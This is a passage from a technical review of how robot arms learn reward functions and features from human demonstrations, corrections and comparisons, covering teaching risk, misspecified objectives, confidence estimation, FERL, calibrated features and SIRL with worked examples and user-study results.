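where μ_T and μ_L are the expected feature totals of the teacher and the learner, with later steps counting for less. Suppose the owner demonstrates a detour of length 1.3 that never crosses the laptop. A robot that represents only length could match it with another path of length 1.3 that spends 0.6 above the laptop. Ignoring the discount for later steps, the bound is 0.89 × 0.6, or about 0.54, and in this case the actual gap is just as large. When the match is only approximate, the general version of the bound adds a term for the mismatch and uses the largest distance between the feature totals of any two policies.

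Perfect demonstrations don't remove the risk. Haug and colleagues describe a row of five cells with rewards rising from −1 on the left to 1 on the right. The learner can tell only whether it is in the middle cell. The best policy goes right and then alternates between the last two cells, but a learner that imitates it may go left and alternate between the two worst cells, which it can't tell apart from the two best. A cautious teacher would do better to alternate between the middle cell and the one to its right. The learner might still alternate between the middle cell and the one to its left, but that mistake would lose less reward.

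In simulated grids with 100 features, Haug and colleagues gave learners random matrices A and had them imitate an optimal teacher. Performance varied less as the teaching risk fell. Learners with a fairly high risk often did well too, so the bound tends to overstate the danger. The risk is zero when the hidden changes don't affect the reward, as when a robot cannot perceive the colour of a wall but its owner doesn't care what colour the wall is.

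### When optimising part of what matters makes things worse

The teaching risk applies to a robot that imitates someone. A robot that optimises a reward can do more damage, because it may find behaviour that no person would have demonstrated. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with L attributes, all of which the person wants more of. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all rise indefinitely, and each has a lowest possible value. The robot's objective includes only J of the L attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to increase that objective.

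If the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, so the process would not have converged.

The minimum may be tolerable, but the main theorem gives the conditions under which the result is a disaster. First, for every level of utility, the set of states that are both possible and at least that good must be bounded. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Second, some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimisation eventually pushes the person's utility to or below any given level, however low. This holds for any choice of J attributes and any optimisation method.

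Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, so utility is 16. The system optimises only revenue and engagement. As these rise and the other two fall, utility climbs, reaching 20 when all four equal 5. If the system continues, revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each, the others reach 0, and utility drops to 14.1. The loss stops there only if 0 is the lowest value an attribute can take.

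Stopping at the peak would have left everyone better off, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this. They assume the robot is efficient, meaning it lowers an omitted attribute only to raise one in its objective. If the objective contains the attributes that currently bring the most utility per unit of resource, small improvements in the objective also improve true utility. A person can keep true utility rising by regularly updating the objective, provided the robot doesn't change the world faster than the person can react. Without the efficiency assumption, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch the robot off at once.

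A partial set of features is also harmless if the robot leaves everything outside its objective unchanged, since any gain on the objective is then a real gain. But this is hard to arrange because the robot would have to avoid affecting things nobody has listed for it.

An arm carrying a mug satisfies the theorem's conditions only loosely, because the most it can do to a laptop is ruin it, which limits the loss. The result still holds qualitatively, since a robot that optimizes only for speed will move any amount closer to the laptop to deliver the mug slightly faster.

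Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, add that the danger depends on capability. They give conditions under which almost any fixed objective that scores outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, an agent with limited capability is safe, and with the right limit it also produces valuable results. They give the example of an untrained humanoid robot, which would fall over harmlessly. A household robot arm that plans a few seconds ahead is probably much closer in capability to that robot than to an agent that could cause catastrophe. The result also doesn't cover robots trained purely to copy human actions, because their objective scores actions instead of outcomes.

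### Low confidence as a warning

To update the objective in time, somebody has to notice that a feature is missing. Haug and colleagues prove that if the teaching risk is above zero, the teacher's best policy looks suboptimal under every reward the learner can express. The proof assumes that the achievable feature totals form a region with a smooth boundary. If there are only a few possible paths, the best one may still look best. A person who acts sensibly given their own features can therefore appear to make mistakes when judged by the robot's features, and the robot might use those apparent mistakes as a sign that a feature is missing.

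Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, turn this into a method of detection. Designers usually fix β, the person's reliability in the Boltzmann model, in advance. Here the robot infers it together with the weights θ. After each human input u, it updates a joint belief b:

b_new(θ, β) ∝ P(u | θ, β) · b(θ, β)

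If some θ explains the input well, the belief moves towards that θ and a high β. If none does, it moves towards a low β for every θ. Bobu and colleagues call the inferred β the robot's situational confidence. The robot flags a possible missing feature when the most probable β is below a threshold for every θ. They restrict θ to length 1 so that values of β are comparable. Otherwise, doubling every weight in θ and halving β would give the same predictions.

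Suppose the robot considers two hypotheses, that the person cares about path length and that the person cares about height. The person can choose among three corrections, with the following costs (negative rewards).

| Correction | Cost if path length matters | Cost if height matters |
|---|---|---|
| Shorten the path | 0 | 1 |
| Lower the hand | 1 | 0 |
| Push the arm sideways | 2 | 2 |

The person pushes the arm sideways because they care about the laptop. At β = 1, the probability of this choice is e⁻² / (e⁰ + e⁻¹ + e⁻²), or about 0.09, under both hypotheses. At β = 0, the model treats the choice as random, so its probability is 0.33. If the robot initially considered the two values of β equally likely, it now assigns a probability of 79 per cent to β = 0. The push does not change the robot's relative belief in the two hypotheses.

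A fixed β is dangerous because repeating the same input can make the robot more confident in a mistake. Suppose the sideways push now has a cost of 3 if path length matters and still 2 if height matters. Both are bad explanations, but height is less bad. A robot with β fixed at 1 then puts 72 per cent on height after one push and 99 per cent after five. A robot that also infers β puts only 53 per cent on height after one push and about 50 per cent after five, by which time it is almost certain that β is 0, a sign that something is wrong.

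What the robot should do next depends on the setting. It can stop and ask, perhaps for a new feature, or ignore the correction and carry on. It can also plan with its whole belief, so that an input its features can't explain barely changes its behaviour.

### Tests with people and a seven-joint arm

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to give demonstrations by guiding a seven-joint JACO arm, which held a cup, across a laptop from a shelf to a table. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. To make the inference manageable, they compared each demonstration with 1,500 sampled trajectories and considered 19 combinations of weights and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100.

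The researchers first asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, which the robot had a feature for. Ten of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right weights. The other two came too close to the laptop. Because of them, when the robot learned from all 12 together, it still found the right weights but with β near 1, compared with 100 for a single good demonstration. People then had to keep the cup away from their own body, which the robot had no feature for. As intended, the robot's belief spread across all the weights at the lowest values of β.

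When people started from a different position, some of the paths that avoided their body also stayed away from the laptop, and the robot interpreted these with high confidence as demonstrations about the laptop. Other people's paths ignored the laptop, and for these the robot's confidence was low, as it should be. When all 12 were combined, its confidence stayed low, although it still slightly favored the laptop explanation.

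In the last case, people had to keep the cup close to the table. The robot had this feature, but its formula added up the distance over the whole path, so the best possible demonstration was to lower the cup to the table immediately and slide it along. Most people lowered it gradually, which scored poorly under the formula. A single demonstration didn't clearly identify the feature, but all 12 together did. The people may not have been noisy here, since the designer's formula may have been a bad description of what "close to the table" means to them.

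Physical corrections are harder, because the robot has to respond while it is moving and has no time for the full calculation. Bobu and colleagues had already developed a shortcut in 2018. The robot finds the smallest push u* that would have changed its known features as much as the person's actual push u did, and estimates

β = k / (2 · (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of dimensions of the push, seven for this arm. If somebody pushes straight down and the hand drops, almost no effort has gone to waste and β is high. If they push hard sideways and the hand drops slightly, a gentle push downwards would have done the same, so β is low. The lower the estimate, the less the robot changes its weights.

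To test the estimate, the researchers had 12 other people each make a single correction to the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person or its angle. The robot did not learn during this test. Afterwards, they calculated β as if the robot had various subsets of the features. β was significantly higher when the robot had the feature the person was correcting (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017), and close to zero when it did not. Yet pushes the robot couldn't explain still changed its known features noticeably, so a robot with a fixed β would have learned from them.

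The researchers then compared the two kinds of robot in a user study, in which 12 participants each used both methods on four tasks. In two tasks the robot carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot had the relevant feature in only one task of each pair. Participants saw the desired trajectory before they began, so that they all had the same goal. The researchers measured regret, the difference in feature values between the ideal trajectory and the one the robot followed.

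The robot that estimated β had significantly lower regret when the feature was missing (p = 0.001), but the methods did not differ significantly when it was present (p = 0.9991). The β-estimating robot's weights also shifted less when the feature was missing (p = 0.0025). Participants reported less unintended learning (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted, as one would expect from a method that keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing without teaching it the right one.

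This is good evidence that the method reduces harm in the setting where the researchers developed it. It is weaker evidence that the method has no downside when the features are complete, since a study of 12 people could miss a modest difference. The 2020 paper reports the same correction experiments as the 2018 paper, so it does not independently confirm them. The robot also used the earlier recordings, made with the same arm and similar features, to learn which values of β to expect. A new robot would need its own calibration, which the researchers could not yet automate.

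### Telling a missing feature from a clumsy teacher

A low β can mean that the robot lacks a feature or that the person is bad at moving robot arms. The robot can also fail to notice a missing feature when it finds a passable explanation for a push and dismisses the rest as slight noise. Bobu and colleagues call this ambiguity perhaps the biggest limitation of their work. They propose collecting more input from more varied situations, because one wrong hypothesis may explain a single demonstration but is less likely to explain many from different starting points.

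Their case studies partly support this. Twelve demonstrations resolved the confusion about the table and reduced the false confidence about the laptop. But twelve demonstrations are a lot to ask of a user, and if the mug, the laptop and the owner's chair always stay in the same places, the demonstrations may never vary enough. The problem also gets worse as the robot's representation grows, because a large set of possible rewards will nearly always contain one that fits, so β will stay high even when the fit is accidental. The method also can't distinguish a missing feature from a person whose choices don't follow the Boltzmann model.

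A robot may not need to distinguish a clumsy push from a missing feature when deciding whether to learn from one push, because caution is sensible in both cases. The distinction matters more over time, because a robot that mistakes clumsiness for a missing feature will keep ignoring corrections it could have used, especially from the people who find the arm hardest to move.

Recent work makes progress on the clumsy teacher. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, replace the single β with one for each feature:

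P(ξ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ · θᵢ · Φᵢ(ξ))

A person may carefully keep the mug upright but forget about the laptop, which gives a high β for tilt and a low β for laptop distance. Because βᵢ and θᵢ appear in the formula only as a product, a person who doesn't care about the laptop (θᵢ near 0) produces the same demonstrations as one who cares but wasn't paying attention (βᵢ near 0).

The robot compares how much each feature varies across demonstrations with how much it varies in simulations where people do or don't optimise that feature. If the mug's distance from the laptop varies widely, the robot says it is uncertain about that distance and asks for new demonstrations with it in mind. The person will now keep the mug away from the laptop if they care about the distance, and will otherwise carry on as before.

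In simulation, the robot recovered the reward faster when it asked about features chosen this way than when it asked about random ones. Neglecting a feature did not always hurt. When the simulated teacher ignored height above the table, the robot's reward was already high, probably because paths that did well on the other features tended to be low too.

Merker and colleagues also had 12 people teach a real Franka arm under three conditions, in which the robot asked for demonstrations without explanation, showed its current behaviour first, or named the feature it was unsure about. Naming the feature raised the normalised reward by 0.021 on average, while the other two conditions lowered it by 0.018 and 0.016 (F(2,22) = 14.94, p < 0.001). The gain is small, and because the researchers made sure the robot always named the right feature, the study doesn't test whether the robot can work out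 which feature to name.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, replaces the extra demonstrations with comparisons. The robot keeps what it learned about well-taught features, discards its beliefs about poorly taught ones, and asks people to compare pairs of trajectories that differ in the poorly taught features. In simulation, this beat the standard way of choosing comparisons by up to 30.8 per cent when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, revising the robot's beliefs and telling people what to look at each improved the learned reward, and doing both improved it more.

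Both methods start from a list of candidate features and look for the ones that the person taught badly. If laptop distance isn't on the list, the robot can't measure its variation or ask about it. The methods could still help indirectly, because once a robot has allowed for inattention to each feature it knows, any input it still can't explain is stronger evidence that a feature is missing. But even if the robot could reliably detect that a feature was missing, it wouldn't know which one, and the person would still have to teach that feature.

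## Teaching a robot one feature at a time

A person who pushes the robot's arm away from a laptop usually knows why, so a robot that can't explain the push can ask the person to teach it the missing feature. Demonstrating the whole task again would teach that feature poorly, because somebody who carries a mug round a laptop also keeps the mug upright and moves in a curve, and the robot could mistake either of these for the point. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) had people teach the missing feature directly, using a method called FERL.

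The person teaches with feature traces, which are guided movements from where the feature is strong to where it is weak. For the laptop, they start with the robot's hand above the keyboard and lead it away until they are comfortable with the distance, then repeat this in other directions and from other heights. They don't have to give a number for "close", which people do unreliably.

### Turning a movement into training data

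FERL assumes that the feature's value never rises along a trace, so each pair of states gives a comparison in which the earlier state has at least as much of the feature as the later one. A trace of n states gives n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so a ten-state trace gives 45.

These comparisons train a small neural network φ, which takes the positions of the robot's joints and nearby objects and outputs the feature's value. The Bradley-Terry model, applied here to single states, gives the probability that state s has more of the feature than state s′:

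P(s > s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

Because the comparisons are probabilistic, the network can tolerate an unsteady hand. Training minimises an ordering loss:

L_order = −Σ log P(s > s′), summed over every pair in which s comes before s′ in the same trace

A pair adds 0.69 to this loss if the two values are equal, 0.31 if the earlier value is higher by 1, and 1.31 if it is lower by 1.

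The ordering loss does not align the values of one trace with those of another. Suppose one trace starts just above the keyboard and leads left, and another starts half a metre higher and leads right. The network could assign values from 1 to 0.6 along the first and from 0.4 to 0 along the second. Every comparison within each trace would be right, but a hand well to the left of the laptop would count as closer to it than a hand directly overhead.

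FERL therefore also assumes that all traces start at the feature's highest value and end at its lowest. A second loss pulls the starts together, and likewise the ends:

L_match = −Σ [log P(s > s′) + log P(s′ > s)], summed over every pair of starts and every pair of ends

The full loss is L = L_order + λ · L_match, where L_match is smallest when the two values in a matched pair are equal. Ten traces of ten states give 450 ordered pairs and only 90 matched pairs, so Bobu and colleagues set λ to 10 and repeated each matched pair five times. If a trace has to start or end partway through the feature's range, the person can mark this with a percentage.

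The 450 ordered pairs come from only ten movements, so they contain much less information than 450 comparisons from across the workspace. The direction and height of the traces therefore matter. The comparisons also don't determine how far apart the values should be. A network can rank every state correctly but have the value drop too steeply near the laptop. Because the robot multiplies that value by a weight, it may then move closer to the laptop than the person wants.

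Once the network is trained, the robot adds the feature to its set with a weight of zero and updates its weights using the push it couldn't explain. In the earlier example, the push lengthened the path by 0.1 and lowered the hand by 0.2, and the robot learned to carry things low. If the push also reduces the new closeness feature by 0.6, closeness changes the most. With a step size of 1 and one weight changed per push, the weight on closeness becomes −0.6 and the weight on height stays the same. The robot then plans a new path.

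### How many traces a feature needs

Bobu and colleagues tested six features on a seven-joint arm, using traces from an expert who knew the algorithm. The features included height above the table, the tilt of a cup and horizontal distance from a laptop. The hardest feature penalised passing over either of two objects and, less strongly, passing between them. The researchers measured the error over 10,000 arm positions, many far from any trace, and divided it by the error of an untrained network.

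Four traces were enough to learn good table and laptop features. With more traces, errors generally fell (F(8,526) = 21.1, p < 0.0001) and the results depended less on which traces the network received. With ten traces, the two-object feature had roughly the right shape but lacked finer detail.

Fully describing the arm and objects takes up to 97 numbers, many of them redundant. With so few examples, the networks often picked up spurious correlations among them. Cutting the input to 36 numbers helped, but some features were still less accurate when the network received both positions and orientations. For the main tests, the researchers therefore gave each network either the 27 position coordinates or the nine numbers for the hand's orientation. The two-object feature became accurate in its details once they cut its input to nine coordinates, three each for the hand and the two objects.

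The designer thus had to choose which aspects of the world the network should see, a choice that FERL was supposed to make less important. The researchers also tried an automatic rule, which used half the traces to train one network on positions and another on orientations, then kept whichever did better on the other half. It chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, but a wrong choice made the feature worse.

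### Comparison with learning from demonstrations alone

In the earlier expert comparison, the robot had to learn every feature from scratch. Bobu and colleagues also tested an easier case, in which the robot lacked only one. In each of three tasks, the true reward weighted one known feature and the missing feature equally. The robot also knew the cup's tilt, which had no weight in the true reward, so the tasks tested whether each method could ignore an irrelevant feature.

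The alternative was deep inverse reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns a reward that makes the demonstrated trajectories likely. The researchers gave this network the known features too. It received up to ten demonstrations, while FERL received up to ten traces, and a demonstration contained more recorded states than a trace.

FERL's reward was closer to the true one at every amount of data (F(1,595) = 335.5, p < 0.0001). Paths planned with FERL's reward also scored better under the true reward (F(1,596) = 15.0, p = 0.0001). FERL's error fell steadily with more traces, but the other network did not improve consistently with more demonstrations.

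Three differences between traces and demonstrations plausibly explain this. A trace only has to convey what matters, while a demonstration must also convey how to trade it off against everything else. Traces also pass through states that good demonstrations avoid, such as holding an object over a keyboard when the task is to carry it carefully. Finally, a trace ranks individual states, whereas a demonstration is evidence only about the total reward of a path.

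The comparison favours FERL in some ways. The true rewards were weighted sums of the kind of feature the expert was teaching, which is the structure FERL assumes. Using the same number of recorded states for each method also doesn't equalise the time or effort people spend. Bobu and colleagues accept that deep inverse reinforcement learning might catch up with more demonstrations, though collecting them would be extra work for the person.

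### What happened when novices taught

The 12 novices who taught the simulated arm with a mouse all had technical backgrounds, and 11 were men. After an instruction video, a manual and a practice feature, each novice gave ten traces for each of three features (table, laptop and person).

The features taught by the 12 participants had much lower errors than untrained networks (p < 0.0001). Their errors did not differ significantly from those of expert-taught features (p = 0.0964), but with so few people that is weak evidence that the two are equal. Several participants said they knew which traces to give but found the mouse frustrating. Participants who taught all three features better than average were more certain, before seeing any results, that the robot had learned correctly (p = 0.001). A robot might therefore get useful information by asking people how well they think they taught it.

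Noisy features can cancel FERL's advantage when the robot has to combine several of them, and FERL has no step for rejecting a bad feature. Bobu and colleagues suggest two ways to add one. The robot could reuse the confidence estimate that prompted the lesson to check whether the new feature explains the person's input, or it could show the person a picture of what it has learned and let them decide whether to keep the feature.

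The study also didn't test whether users could identify the feature they need to teach, which may be the hardest part for someone at home. The researchers told participants which features to teach and showed them what each one looked like. Some features are hard to demonstrate even for a person who knows exactly what they want. Bobu and colleagues give the example of comfort, where it isn't obvious where to start a trace. They also expect people to find hard constraints cumbersome to teach. Part of the difficulty is that the ordering loss favours a drop at every step, while a constraint stays flat and then changes all at once.

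### Teaching features that a camera can measure

The FERL experiments gave the network the laptop's exact position. A real robot often has only a point cloud, a set of points on the surfaces visible to its depth camera. Learning a feature directly from point clouds can take thousands of labelled examples.

In *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*, Bobu, Paxton and colleagues (2021) ask people for fewer labels. They teach a robot concepts such as "near" or "upright", each of which assigns a scene a value from 0 to 1. Training uses a simulator that provides the exact position, orientation and size of every object. A person labels simulated scenes as positive or negative, and a small network learns the concept from these exact measurements. This network then labels 80,000 more scenes, which are used to train a larger network that receives only point clouds. The real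 robot can use the larger network without the simulator.

Random scenes contain few positive examples of many concepts. Two objects placed at random, for example, rarely end up one above the other. For seven of the nine concepts tested, there was about one positive scene for every 12 negative ones. The robot therefore used a mix of random scenes, scenes that its current version of the concept rated near 0.5, and slightly altered copies of positive examples it had already found. It also asked a few general questions, such as whether the size of the objects mattered, and dropped measurements that were irrelevant. These questions sped up learning for all nine concepts.

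After 500 labels, the point-cloud network classified at least 80 per cent of test scenes correctly for most concepts. Half of the test scenes were positive, so guessing would score 50 per cent. A network trained on point clouds using only the human labels eventually reached about 70 per cent on the three simplest concepts. On the other six, which depend on an object's orientation, it did no better than chance.

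An expert can label 100 scenes in two minutes, so 500 labels take about ten. Letting the person arrange each scene gives more informative examples but takes ten minutes per 100. With the general questions added, that approach levelled off after 200 to 300 scenes, or 20 to 30 minutes of work, so quickly labelling well-chosen scenes seems a better use of the person's time.

The labels for these accuracy tests, though, came from a program that applied exact definitions of the concepts, not from people. Performance held up when up to about 10 per cent of the labels were flipped at random, but Bobu and colleagues caution that people's mistakes may not be random. People are probably least consistent about borderline cases, which are also the scenes the robot tends to ask about. The method also requires a simulator that records whatever the concept depends on. For "too full to carry over a laptop",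 it would have to record the amount of coffee as well as the mug's position and size.

On a real Franka arm, the learned concepts produced good placements for objects the robot had not seen before. The moved object sometimes collided with the other one because the planner had no collision constraint, so a set of features that includes "near" also needs "not touching" to be complete.

### When a feature matters only sometimes

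Even a well-taught feature can matter in one situation and not in another. Keeping away from a stove makes sense when it is hot but wastes time when it is cold. A reward that gives distance from the stove a single fixed weight can't express this.

As a made-up example, let d be the distance from the stove, where 0 is directly above it and 1 is well clear of it. The direct path has d = 0 and length 1.0, and the detour has d = 1 and length 1.3. If the reward is d minus length, the detour gets −0.3 and the direct path gets −1.0, so the detour gets the higher reward whether the stove is on or off.

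Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, replace d with a calibrated feature, which is the output of a small network that receives the original feature and the full state. They argue that the person's underlying preference for safety stays the same and only the importance of the distance changes. In the example, the calibrated feature could be 1 − h(1 − d), where h is the stove's heat from 0 to 1. When the stove is cold, the feature equals 1 at any distance, so the direct path scores 0 and beats the detour, which scores −0.3. When the stove is fully hot, the feature equals d and the detour wins. The robot switches paths at h = 0.3, although the reward weights never change. The robot has to learn both the formula and the fact that heat is the relevant part of the state.

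The person teaches it by answering contextual feature queries. In each query, the person sees two states and chooses the one in which the robot better respects a named feature, given the context, or answers that the two are equal. Answering "equal" for two positions near a cold stove teaches the robot that distance doesn't matter when the stove is cold. Training again uses Bradley-Terry comparisons, and equal answers count ten times as much as the others.

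Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested this with simulated people in three tabletop scenes, where the robot carried a block of varying weight, a cup of varying fullness or a utensil of varying sharpness. They compared the method with networks that learned a shared representation from up to 50 different training rewards. Each method learned its representation from the same number of queries, 100 when context affected one feature and 300 when it affected all three. Each then learned ten new rewards, using a few comparisons per reward.

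The largest gap was in the block scene when context affected only stove distance. With five comparisons per reward, calibrated features reached 80.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 65.3 per cent for the best alternative. When context affected all three features, calibrated features led by 3.9 to 9.8 percentage points with five or ten comparisons. The wider gaps are partly due to the set-up, because the experiment specified which feature depended on context and the calibrated method could use all 100 queries on it. The simulated people's rewards were also weighted sums of calibrated features, as the method assumes.

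The learned features sometimes failed in the cases that motivated them. With the stove off or the cup empty, distance still had some effect on their values. With the cup full, the laptop feature was low almost everywhere instead of rising at the edge of the workspace. Randomly chosen pairs of states rarely covered these cases well enough.

### How people rated their own calibrated features

Twelve people, aged 22 to 65, then taught two calibrated features in person. One was distance from a stove, adjusted for how hot the stove was, and the other was distance from a person, adjusted for how sharp the utensil was. They answered 100 queries for each feature, which took roughly eight to ten minutes. They then inspected four unlabelled versions of the feature, each trained on a different number of their answers, and rated how well each matched their preference on a scale from 4 to 28.

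| Answers used | Rating, stove distance | Rating, distance from person | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original feature) | 13.7 | 10.9 | 3.29 |
| 25 | 18.3 | 20.5 | 2.92 |
| 50 | 22.6 | 22.0 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 22.6 | 22.8 | 1.79 |

Every calibrated version scored significantly higher than the original feature, and 50 answers were significantly better than 25. The last 50 answers added little. However, participants judged coloured maps of the feature's values and never saw a robot act on them. The researchers also told them which part of the context to teach, so the study didn't test whether people would think of it themselves.

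Seven of the 12 wrote some version of "further away when hotter" as their preference for the stove. The others had their own rules. One wanted the robot's hand kept out of a fixed circle around the stove whatever it was holding, and another made an exception when the robot was holding a spatula.

### The price of a readable list

The strongest argument for these methods is that people can check the result one feature at a time. Participants in the calibration study could tell better versions from worse ones without knowing how much data had gone into each. Checking is easiest for distances, which can be drawn as a map of the room, and harder for rotations.

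The features are also reusable. In the simulations, the researchers used the same calibrated features for all ten new rewards, and the features worked best when left unchanged. But reuse depends on the range of situations in which the person taught the feature. For example, a FERL laptop feature will work after somebody moves the laptop only if the traces include the laptop in different places.

The drawback is that the person must teach each feature separately. At the speeds reported, labelling a concept and then calibrating it would take about 20 minutes, so ten features would take more than three hours. The person must also think of all ten. FERL partly avoids this by waiting for the person to correct the robot, but people can correct only the mistakes they see, and by then the robot may already have moved the mug over the laptop.

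After teaching each feature, the person still has to show the robot how the features trade off. This again requires attention to all of them at once, so people may neglect some. Merker and colleagues add that a feature may rarely matter in the training scene, for example when an obstacle sits at the edge of the workspace.

Sharing features between users could reduce how much each person has to teach the robot. About half the participants in the calibration study had the same general preference for each feature, and Forsey-Smerek and colleagues suggest starting from a common version and personalising it. They didn't test how many fewer answers each person would need to give, or whether people would notice when the common version was wrong for them.

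## Learning a whole representation from comparisons between behaviours

Someone who can't say what bothers them about the way a robot carries a mug can't teach the robot that feature, but they can often say which of several trips across the kitchen were alike. Bobu, Liu and colleagues built *SIRL* (similarity-based implicit representation learning) to use these judgements. The robot learns a whole feature embedding from them, so nobody has to list the features or teach them one by one.

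The method assumes that a person's preferences change more often than the features behind them. Someone might want their favourite mug carried close to the table one day in case it slips, but want the robot to stay well above the table another day because steam from a hot meal interferes with its perception. They might want a full mug kept away from the laptop, but allow a single espresso near it to leave the rest of the table free. These preferences all depend on two features, height and distance from the laptop. A robot that already represents both should need few further answers to learn each reward.

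### Picking the two most alike

In each query, the person watches three trajectories and picks the two that are most alike. Asking whether two trajectories are similar would require a threshold for "similar", and people judge relative similarity better than absolute similarity. A neural network φ turns each trajectory into a short vector, and the distance between two trajectories is

d(ξ₁, ξ₂) = ‖φ(ξ₁) − φ(ξ₂)‖²

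Training minimises a triplet loss. For an anchor A, a trajectory P that the person grouped with it, and the odd one out N, the loss is

L(A, P, N) = max(d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0)

The loss is zero when N is at least the margin α farther from A than P is. Either of the two chosen trajectories could serve as the anchor, so SIRL computes the loss both ways and adds the results.

Suppose one path goes round the laptop on the left, a second goes round it on the right, and a third goes left but clips the laptop's corner. The person says the first two are most alike because both avoid the laptop. The untrained network places the paths mainly by where they go in the room, at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1). With α = 1, the loss is 4 − 1 + 1 = 4 with the left-hand detour as the anchor and 4 − 5 + 1 = 0 with the right-hand detour as the anchor, for a total of 4. Training might then move the paths to (0,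 0), (0.5, 0) and (0, 2). The squared distance between the two detours is now 0.25, and the squared distance from each to the path that clips the laptop is at least 4, so the loss is zero. Distances between paths now depend less on which side they take and more on whether they hit the laptop.

The loss depends only on distances, so rotating the whole embedding leaves it unchanged, and nothing ties a single component to a single feature.

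Once the embedding is trained, the robot keeps it fixed and uses the Bradley-Terry model to learn each person's reward from ordinary comparisons between two trajectories. The reward network takes the embedding as input instead of the raw trajectory.

### Simulated teachers

Bobu, Liu and colleagues first tested SIRL with simulated people in two settings. The first was a five-by-five grid with a laptop and two obstacles. The four features that mattered were the distance to each object and the final angle of the robot's hand. The second was a simulated seven-joint arm, where the features were height above the table, whether the hand was upright, horizontal distance from a laptop, and distance from a person, with positions in front of the person counting as closer. The simulated person answered each query by computing the four features and picking the two trajectories with the closest values.

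The alternatives to SIRL were an untrained random network, several networks that learned from preferences, and an autoencoder, which learns to compress trajectories and reconstruct them. The preference networks learned from the same number of answers as SIRL, between 100 and 1,000, but each answer was a simulated person's preference between two trajectories. The answers came either from one simulated person who weighted all the features equally, or from 10 or 50 with different rewards.

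Feature prediction error, described earlier, measures how well a linear layer can predict the true features from the embedding. Test preference accuracy measures how well the embedding works for its intended use, learning new rewards. The robot learns 20 new rewards on top of the embedding, using between 10 and 190 comparisons for each, and the score is the share of unseen comparisons that those rewards predict correctly.

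SIRL's lead in feature prediction carried over to learning new rewards. In the grid, 100 queries worked about as well as 1,000. The arm needed more data. With 100 queries, SIRL without pretraining predicted preferences no better than chance, but with 1,000 it beat every alternative. Pretraining SIRL as an autoencoder helped in the grid but hurt on the arm, where the autoencoder performed poorly on a large input of correlated numbers.

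The random network often beat the networks pretrained on preferences. A network trained on one person's preferences may learn that person's reward and little else. Spreading the same number of answers over many people leaves too few to learn each person's reward, and in the grid the network trained on 50 people represented the features worse than the random one. The version with 10 people did better, but a designer wouldn't know the right number in advance. Similarity queries avoid this choice because the answers don't depend on any particular reward.

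The simulations favour SIRL in one respect. The simulated person compared trajectories by their distance in a space of features, which is how the triplet loss assumes people judge. Real people may not judge this way, and if they do, they are certainly less consistent.

### Ten real teachers

Ten people aged 20 to 28, most with technical backgrounds, then answered 100 similarity queries each about the simulated arm. Only height and distance from the laptop mattered this time. Each person then received a scenario and answered 100 preference queries based on it. In one scenario, the robot should stay high above the table to avoid smoke in the kitchen. The researchers trained one embedding on all 1,000 similarity answers and compared it with a random network, the best realistic alternative on the simulated arm.

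SIRL's embedding was about twice as predictive of the two features (p < 0.0001). Rewards learned using it also predicted people's preferences better (F(1,18) = 6.02, p = 0.025), but the advantage was much smaller than in simulation. The interface explains some of the difference, because participants saw a three-dimensional scene on a flat screen and sometimes changed their minds about similarity when they rotated the view.

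Some participants also had trouble trading off the two features. This problem is more basic, because SIRL assumes that people can judge similarity without consulting their preferences.

### Whether similarity is free of preference

Suppose path A is low and far from the laptop, B is low and near it, and C is high and far from it. Someone who worries about the laptop will probably group A with C because both are far from it, and someone who cares about height will group A with B because both are low. The answer depends on which feature matters more to the person, so someone with no view on that can only guess.

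Similarity judgements leave out the direction of a preference. A person who wants the mug near the laptop and one who wants it far away can both group A with C, so one embedding can serve opposite rewards, as SIRL is designed to allow. But the judgements still depend on how much each feature matters to the person, so they are only partly free of preference.

This affects how widely the robot can reuse the embedding. If people answer while thinking about full mugs, they may treat differences in height as trivial, and training will shrink those differences. The fixed embedding may then no longer distinguish heights well enough for the steaming meal. Bobu, Liu and colleagues expect people to answer with their whole range of everyday tasks in mind, which would protect features that matter only sometimes. Their newly briefed participants had no such range, and the researchers think this partly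 explains the difficulty. SIRL also did slightly better with the six people whose assigned preferences involved both features. This is a hint that the embedding had mixed the two.

A direct test would be to give people the same triplets before and after assigning them a preference and count how many answers change. The study didn't run this test. The researchers suggest remedies such as giving less weight to answers that took a long time, or building the embedding in stages so that later queries can focus on the features already found.

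### Using preferences to train a visual encoder

RAPL, or representation-aligned preference-based learning, asks people what they prefer instead of asking for a neutral judgement. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023) developed it in *What Matters to You?* for robots whose rewards depend on camera images. Such a robot usually starts with a visual encoder, a network pretrained on many images that turns each frame into a short vector. The encoder may respond strongly to the robot's own arm or the background, and only weakly to what the user cares about.

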